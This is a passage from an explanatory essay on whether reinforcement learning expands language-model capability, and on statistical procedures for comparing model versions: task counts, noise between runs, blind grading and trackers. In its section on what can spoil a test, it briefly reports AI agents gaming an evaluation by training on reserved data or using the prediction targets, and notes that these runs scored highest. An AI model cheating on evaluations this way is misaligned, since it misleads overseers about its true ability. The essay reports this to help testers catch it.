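One reply is that the RL runs were too short. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and found solution strategies beyond the base model's. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that ProRL's clearest gains came on puzzles where the base model did badly. It also reports that a small Qwen model never fully solved a problem from one family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved them all after RL in several stages. This shows that RL can add ability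 in at least one narrow case.

Results from 2026 on ordinary maths problems have mostly supported Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes without qualification that RL does not expand ability, but the drop in pass@64 is weak evidence for that, since it would be a single problem on a set of 30.

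A lower total can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. RL made some of them solvable, but as training continued, the model became unable to solve more and more problems that it could solve before. The changes in the chess models were also mixed. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it made the model more likely to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen, but also some wrong ones.

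For agents, the evidence leans towards new ability. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. With 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved 251 of 300 test problems, up from 243 before RL. It gained ten of the 200 search questions and lost two, with no net change on the 100 maths problems, where it had no tool. A split as uneven as ten to two would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so the effect is small but probably real.

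A larger effect is plausible on longer tasks, where gains at each step compound. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts, but at 95% per step it will succeed 36% of the time. The improved model does nothing new at any single step, but rerunning the old model could not have produced this result in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that RL builds new abilities out of smaller tasks the model can already solve.

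*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, although their individual steps were not better on average. In a programming task, RL had mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes. When both models faced the same situation, the RL-trained one made the better move only 46.8% of the time. After a deliberately inserted mistake, it made the better move 67.3% of the time and finished the task in 38.5% of cases, against 22.9% for the base model.

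That advantage shrank when the researchers allowed only a few turns, and on some tasks the base model did better than the trained one. People who give a model short jobs could therefore miss most of what this kind of training adds.

Most of these findings make sense if RL needs some successes to learn from. In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve, showed it a teacher's solutions, and then resumed RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256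 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain presumably came from the teacher rather than from RL.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a threshold in a simpler setting, where a model had to learn to change course after its own failures. When training included enough successes, the model learned to switch and applied this to other rules; otherwise it kept its old habit. Close to the threshold the result depended on luck, so a single run could have supported either side of the dispute.

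How much RL improves a model also depends on its earlier training. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL added more than 22 points to pass@128 on hard problems when pretraining had included a limited number of difficult examples, and much less when pretraining had covered them thoroughly. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but after a stage of imitation training it only made the model more reliable at what it could already do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that RL makes models more reliable on problems they can already solve and may add new abilities near the edge of their competence.

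All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the frontier ones, usually trained with far less RL. It still suggests that RL can add new abilities, although many short RL runs on maths problems add little or no new ability.

### What does this mean for someone who gets one attempt?

A user who asks once gets the pass@1 success rate, which RL raised from 10.2% to 28.3% in the Qwen2.5-7B table. The base model's 69.1% is available only to someone who can make 256 attempts and recognise a correct one. RL is an efficiency gain for that person, but it raises the highest success rate that everyone else can reach.

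The finding also doesn't imply that RL is about to run out of gains. If RL could only make existing solutions more reliable, the base model's score with many attempts, 69.1%, would be a rough limit on the RL-trained model's score with one. The RL-trained model scored 28.3%, about 41 points lower, so most of the possible gain remained even on this pessimistic view.

Late in training, the model truly stalled on new problems, well below the theoretical limit, even though it appeared to be learning fast. Between steps 150 and 450, its one-attempt score on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its score on held-out problems rose by only 3.2 points.

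### A forecast that reasoning gains would flatten

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied the idea of an S-curve to the whole industry. In February 2026, they proposed that a model's time horizon is the product of two things:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates roughly add. If the base improves by 5% a month and the reasoning factor by 10%, the horizon grows by about 15% a month. Once reasoning levels off, growth falls to 5%. If each new technology takes off as the last one flattens, the series can look like smooth exponential growth until no new one arrives. By the same logic, only the reasoning part can still grow in a generation built on one base model.

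They fitted this forecasting model to METR's data on 15 leading AI models, the latest from November 2025. According to the fit, growth in base models was fastest in November 2024, and growth in reasoning would be fastest in June 2026. METR's exponential trend, in which horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, gave similar predictions until early July 2026. After that, the exponential trend kept rising while the forecasting model's curve flattened.

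So far the exponential has fit the data better. METR's November 2026 update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, and GPT-6 Astra's ECI score in September was slightly above Epoch AI's trend line. The assumption about base models has held up worst. OpenAI's pretraining loss, nearly flat before 2026, began to fall much faster in the month the forecast came out.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that their forecasts for 2026 already looked much too conservative a month after they had made them. Ge and colleagues had also fitted a single S-curve, which matched the past data best, partly because it was the only curve they had fitted to minimise that error. It put the point of fastest growth in June 2025. This kind of S-curve levels off at twice its height at that point, but if horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the older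 pace that METR (2026) reports, they would have passed that ceiling by early January 2026. With 15 data points, a close fit is very weak evidence of where growth will end.

Ge and colleagues offered their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and said that a new breakthrough would change the outcome. The structure of their model may prove more accurate than its dates. METR's researchers think that OpenAI's recent progress has come more from better base models and less from better use of long reasoning, which is the kind of shift the model describes.

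### Other reasons for a late slowdown

A series can slow down even if its training method still works, if the developer hasn't released its best model. Of the possible causes of a slowdown, this is the best documented. METR's assessment of Anthropic included an unreleased model that scored higher than any of the company's public ones, and OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. These documents show that the models existed, but not that holding them back slowed a public series. A release delay looks like a stall only if it grows. If a company always waits three months before releasing a model, the public sees the same rate of progress three months late.

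A developer may also run out of useful training tasks, though the evidence for this comes from experiments rather than developers' accounts of their own frontier models. The model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same grade. With 16 attempts, that happens 85% of the time for a problem the model solves either 1% or 99% of the time. As the model improves, more of its old problems become too easy to be useful, and the hardest may never have been useful. Khatri and colleagues dropped both kinds and trained repeatedly on the rest. A frontier developer can write new tasks of the right difficulty, so training would stall for this reason only if good tasks became too scarce or expensive.

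The remaining possibility is that the developer has moved its computers to the next base model. The results for Llama 4 Scout suggest a clear incentive to do this, since each hour of RL probably produces larger gains on a better base model. But the evidence that this explains any particular slowdown is circumstantial. A forum user suggested that Anthropic did something like this with Opus 4.7, but inferred it from dates and scores, not from a record of how the company used its computers.

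## How can someone test whether a new version is really better?

Outsiders can rarely see how a developer trained a model, but anyone who still has access to two versions can compare them on their own work. The main obstacle is that a model often succeeds at a task in one run and fails at it in another. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 in its first two runs and 0.70 in its third. Qwen would therefore look better than Gemini in a comparison of first runs and worse in a comparison of third runs.

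Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between repeated runs. They tested three models in two harnesses, at two settings for the randomness of the output, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, and it persisted even with the randomness set to zero. In one pair of attempts, the first 93 tokens were identical. One attempt then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and failed, while the other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole folder and solved the task. An announced gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be noise.

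### A procedure

1. Write down a prediction, including the smallest gain that would matter. For example, "at $2 per task, the new version will solve at least ten more of my tasks per hundred."
2. Collect private tasks that represent the real work, and include some that the old version has failed.
3. Freeze the prompts, harness, skills, tools and effort settings, and record the exact name of each model version.
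4. Choose about three budgets per task, in tokens, money or minutes, and give both versions the same ones. The largest should be well above normal use.
5. Run both versions on every task at every budget, several times, in random order and over the same days. Start each attempt in a fresh session with a clean copy of the files.
6. Remove the version names from the results, shuffle them, and grade them before looking up which version produced which.
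7. Plot score against budget for both versions, with margins of error, and compare the whole curves.

Good tasks are the hardest part to prepare. Fullscript, a health-care technology company, describes its task set in *benchmarking the agents that write our code*. Some tasks represent everyday work, while others contain a trap that a plausible answer can miss. The company finds that models differ on the tasks with traps. Each task has a brief for the model and a hidden answer key with tests. Before adding a coding task, Fullscript checks that the hidden test fails on the unrepaired code, since a test that already passes can't show whether a model fixed the problem.

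Testing a new version on tasks the old one failed can make it look better than it is. Suppose the old version solves each of 100 tasks 70% of the time. It will fail about 30 of them on the first try, but would solve about 21 of those 30 if it tried again. A new version of equal ability would also solve about 21, and so would seem to have fixed most of the old version's failures. The old version therefore has to retry the failed tasks alongside the new one.

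The trouble with Claude Code in spring 2026 shows why a test has to keep the settings fixed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, there were three causes. Anthropic deliberately made two of the changes, lowering the default effort from high to medium and later adding an instruction to keep answers very short. The third cause was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. None of this affected the API, the interface through which programs call a model directly, so a test that used the API with fixed settings would have avoided all three.

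Default settings can also differ between versions. After these repairs, Claude Code ran Opus 4.7 at extra-high effort by default and older models at high effort. A user who switched from Opus 4.6 and kept the default was comparing two effort levels as well as two models. The same effort label can also mean different amounts of work in different versions, so the tester should record the tokens each attempt used.

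The comparison procedure is itself worth testing first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two suitable checks. The first compares two separate sets of answers from the same model. If the procedure keeps finding a winner, something is wrong with it. The second compares two conditions that are known to differ, such as one model at its lowest and highest effort. If the procedure can't detect that difference, it is unlikely to detect a smaller one. The paper also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small, which would make the true ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

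### How many tasks does it take?

Suppose the old version solves 70% of tasks and the new one 75%. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the tester needs about 1,250 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

If both versions do the same tasks, about 470 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point improvement. This assumes that the versions disagree on 15% of the tasks, with 10% solved only by the new version and 5% only by the old one. The other 85% cancel out, including all the tasks that are easy or impossible for both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the versions disagree. A free program, *evalci* (2026), runs the comparison and calculates the number of tasks needed.

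A company can afford this test, but it is expensive for one person. The operator of a public tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 coding tasks a day estimated the API cost at $100 to $150 a day, or $2 to $3 per task. At that price, running each of the two versions once on 470 tasks would cost roughly $1,900 to $2,800.

Repeating each task helps up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks, which for 80% power at the 5% level is:

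n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A² ÷ K_A + σ_B² ÷ K_B) ÷ δ²

- **δ** is the smallest gain the test should detect.
- **ω²** is how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task.
- **σ_A²** and **σ_B²** are how much each version's results vary between attempts at the same task.
- **K_A** and **K_B** are the numbers of attempts per task.

More attempts per question shrink only the last two terms. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one attempt to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Miller sets ω² at 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8.) Beyond ten attempts, only adding questions helps much.

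Comparing models question by question can help more when the models are similar, as neighbouring versions usually are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considered a programming test with 164 questions and models that solve about half of them. If only the overall scores are compared, they must differ by 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 if the results are also averaged over many attempts.

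Detecting a small gain takes many runs, even on a large test. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate from their measurements that detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified typically takes nine full runs of each version, or 4,500 attempts per version. A one-point gain takes 36 runs of each. These figures account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks, so they apply only to those 500 tasks.

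*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested agents on a single job, improving a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The researchers scored the result on a million flights the agents had not seen. They ran three harnesses 52 times each with a small model, and again with a larger one from the same family. The larger model was clearly better on average, but its advantage (0.0091 on their scale) was smaller than the typical variation between identical runs (0.0107). When one run of each model was compared, the smaller model did better 28% of the time. Someone who judges a new version by trying it on one project is in a similar position.

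Large gains are much easier to detect. Princeton HAL's *Claude Code*, a page from a university leaderboard of agents, gives results for four Claude models in the same harness on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results from published code. The percentages fit a set of 45 tasks:

| Model | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42% | $332 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | $87 |
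| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | $66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | $68 |

If each model made one attempt per task, the 36-point gain from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is far too large to be chance, even without comparing results task by task. The 16-point gain between the two Sonnets isn't significant without that comparison, but might be with it. The fall in Opus's cost was mostly due to a price cut. The old and new prices Willison lists show a drop of two thirds, which alone would have reduced the cost from $332 to about $111.

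### What can a user with 20 tasks conclude?

A user with 20 tasks can detect a very large difference but not a typical late-generation update. Miller's formula, with the same assumptions and ω² at 1/12, gives these approximate limits:

| Attempts per task by each version | Smallest detectable gain on similar tasks in general | Smallest detectable gain on these 20 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 36 points |
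| 5 | 24 points | 16 points |
| 10 | 21 points | 11 points |

The last two columns correspond to what NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of guidance that the US standards agency published in February 2026, calls generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy, which covers the exact questions in a test, but not in generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough for someone who runs the same 20 reports every month, but someone whose work changes every week needs generalized accuracy.

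With one attempt per task, a simple rule replaces the formula. For the difference between two versions to be significant at the 5% level, their results have to differ on at least six tasks. If they differ on exactly six, the same version has to do better on all of them (p = 0.03). Doing better on five out of five isn't enough (p = 0.06).

Seeing no difference between two versions is weak evidence of a stall. If the versions get different results on four of the 20 tasks, and each does better on two, the measured gain is zero, but the margin of error is about 20 points either way. This user could have missed an improvement larger than most new versions bring.

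Twenty tasks can still reveal a new ability on a particular task. Suppose each version attempts every task five times, and on one task the old version always fails while the new one always succeeds. If the versions were equally good at every task, the chance of seeing this on even one of the 20 would be at most 2%. The result shows a real difference on that task, but not how common such tasks are. For an extremely hard problem, one success can be enough to show a new ability. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because the chance of success beforehand was close to zero.

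The usual formula for error bars is also unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it gives a margin of error of zero when a model solves 20 out of 20 tasks. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20 and from 48% to 85% for 14 out of 20. It also found that even with 100 tasks, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

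Repeated attempts at a task don't count as extra tasks. Five attempts at each of 20 tasks give 20 independent averages, not 100 independent results. Tasks drawn from the same document or codebase may not be independent either. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

### Blind comparison when there is no right answer

For a report, a design or a piece of advice, the tester can put the two versions' answers side by side and pick the better one. A second person or a small script should first remove the names and any formatting that reveals which version wrote an answer, and decide at random which answer goes on the left.

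If the versions were equally good, each would win about half the time. In 20 comparisons on different tasks, 15 wins for one version give a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, and 14 wins give 0.12. But if the tester truly prefers the new version 60% of the time, it has only about a 13% chance of winning 15 or more. Detecting a preference this small with 80% power takes about 195 comparisons. The tester should allow ties, leave them out of the calculation and report how many there were, since 12 ties out of 20 would show that the tester often had no preference.

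Graders often favour longer answers, which skews the comparison when one version writes more. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as wordier than Opus 4.6, so a grader who knows this can also guess which answer came from which model. Asking both versions to be brief can hurt their performance. Anthropic tried this in Claude Code, and one of its evaluations later showed a 3% drop for both models. It is better to grade against a checklist written in advance, then check whether the result holds among pairs of similar length. A tester who uses an AI model as the grader should also swap the order of the answers and check a sample by hand.

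It is worth recording why each version fails as well as how often, because two versions that fail equally often may do so for different reasons. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and gave a main reason whenever they asked for changes. The patch might not work, might break other code, or might be poorly written.

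### Reading the result

| What the curves show | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The new version scores higher at the largest budget, where the old version's curve has gone flat | A higher ceiling, which is a capability gain |
| Both reach the same score, but the new version needs less | The same ceiling at lower cost, which is an efficiency gain |
| The new version is better in the new harness but not in the old one | A gain that depends on the harness; the old version needs a test in the new harness too |
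| The scores are equal, and the margin of error excludes any gain that would matter | No meaningful difference on this kind of task |
| The scores are equal, but the margin is wide | No conclusion; the test needs more tasks or attempts |
| Both versions solve nearly everything, or nearly nothing | The tasks can't separate the versions |

The flat curve in the first row matters because an old version that was still improving at the largest budget might have caught up with more tokens. In the third row, the tester has to run all four combinations of old and new model and harness to measure how much each contributed to the gain.

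Only the fourth row supports a claim that capability has stalled, and it requires a large test. If two versions attempted 470 tasks, got different results on 15% of them and scored the same overall, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points either way. That result would rule out a five-point gain but not a three-point one.

Making more comparisons raises the chance of finding a false difference. Three budgets and four kinds of task give 12 comparisons. If they were independent and the versions were equal, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 46%. The prediction from step 1 protects against this because it fixes which comparison counts. *evalci* can also correct for the number of comparisons.

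### What can spoil the test?

Developers retire old versions, after which nobody outside the company can run them. A user who will want to compare the current version with the next one should run the full set of tasks now, at every budget, and keep the outputs. After the old version is retired, they can still compare its outputs blind with the new version's. But they can't give the old version a larger budget or a new task, so they may be unable to tell whether the new version is more capable or just worked longer.

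A hosted model can also change without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used the same model names and harness versions throughout, but could not control which build the hosting company served. Alternating between the two versions being compared reduces the bias from changes that affect both. Repeating some of the earliest attempts at the end of the test would reveal a large change in either version.

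Leaked answers usually help the newer version more. If someone published the solution to a task after the old version's knowledge cutoff but before the new one's, only the new version could have learned it in training. An agent may also find the answer while it works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. Private tasks avoid most of these leaks, at least until the user sends them to a company that trains on customers' data. On a larger scale, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST now tests models on blind datasets.

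An agent can also score well by breaking the rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of 312 runs trained on data reserved for checking or computed statistics from the data they were supposed to predict. Those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs, so a tester should examine the best results at least as closely as the failures.

Finally, the tasks may be too easy. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. The best models have since nearly solved GPQA Diamond too. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* notes that scores on the older coding tests approached 100%, possibly because the problems had leaked into training data. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety gives this kind of ceiling as the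 reason for moving to a harder test.

*Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, describes a test with far more room for scores to improve. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the test's 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Cognition ran each model five times at every effort level, which is close to the procedure above, but its headline figure is each model's score at its best effort level. That figure is useful for judging the most a model can do, but it can't show an efficiency gain.

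### Trackers that follow one model over time

Some people rerun fixed tests on the same product to see whether it gets worse after release. Marginlab, a company that says it has no ties to model developers, built a tracker that runs 50 tasks a day, after Anthropic published an account in September 2025 of earlier quality problems. The tracker runs the tasks in Claude Code itself so that it can detect faults in the harness as well as changes in the model.

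Fifty tasks are few for a daily measurement. If the model solves about half of them, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points either way. Over a week it falls to about 5 points, and the tracker's operator agrees that weekly figures are more sensitive. A co-author of SWE-bench suggested using 300 tasks and running them five or ten times a day. Anthropic introduced a fault into Claude Code on January 26, 2026, and reversed it on January 28. The tracker made only about 100 attempts in those two days, so it could have detected the fault only if it was severe.

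Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes a second tracker, which charts daily results on SWE-Bench Pro with 90% intervals. Even if nothing changed in 95 days, about ten of those intervals would miss the true rate. Anyone who looks for a bad day after reading complaints online will therefore probably find one. A steady drop over several weeks is much stronger evidence of a real decline.

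Trackers test the same version repeatedly, so they can show whether the old version was working normally when users formed their impression of it. Opus 4.6 was not working normally in March and early April 2026. A flat line on a tracker isn't evidence of a stall, because the model is supposed to stay the same.

Official evaluations have the same weaknesses as private ones, and guidance is still developing. In early 2026 NIST asked for comments on draft advice, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the draft advice is for evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalise beyond what a benchmark covers.

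### What only developers could add

A customer can measure whether one version is better than another, but not whether further training of the same base model has stopped producing gains. Developers could show this by publishing scores for successive checkpoints they save during post-training of one base model, along with the amount of RL computation used to reach each. The scores would have to come from tasks outside the training set, because a model can keep improving on its training problems long after it has nearly stopped improving on others. Token budgets would also have to be fixed, because otherwise gains from longer answers could be mistaken for a higher capability ceiling.

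Testing a series of checkpoints could detect much smaller gains than comparing two releases. Wang gives an example of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Developers often test their checkpoints anyway, so the added precision might take them little extra work.

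AI labs could also apply the same post-training to an old and a new base model and publish both results. If the old base gained almost as much as the new one, the post-training would account for most of the next generation's improvement. If the old base gained little, it was probably close to its limit under that method.
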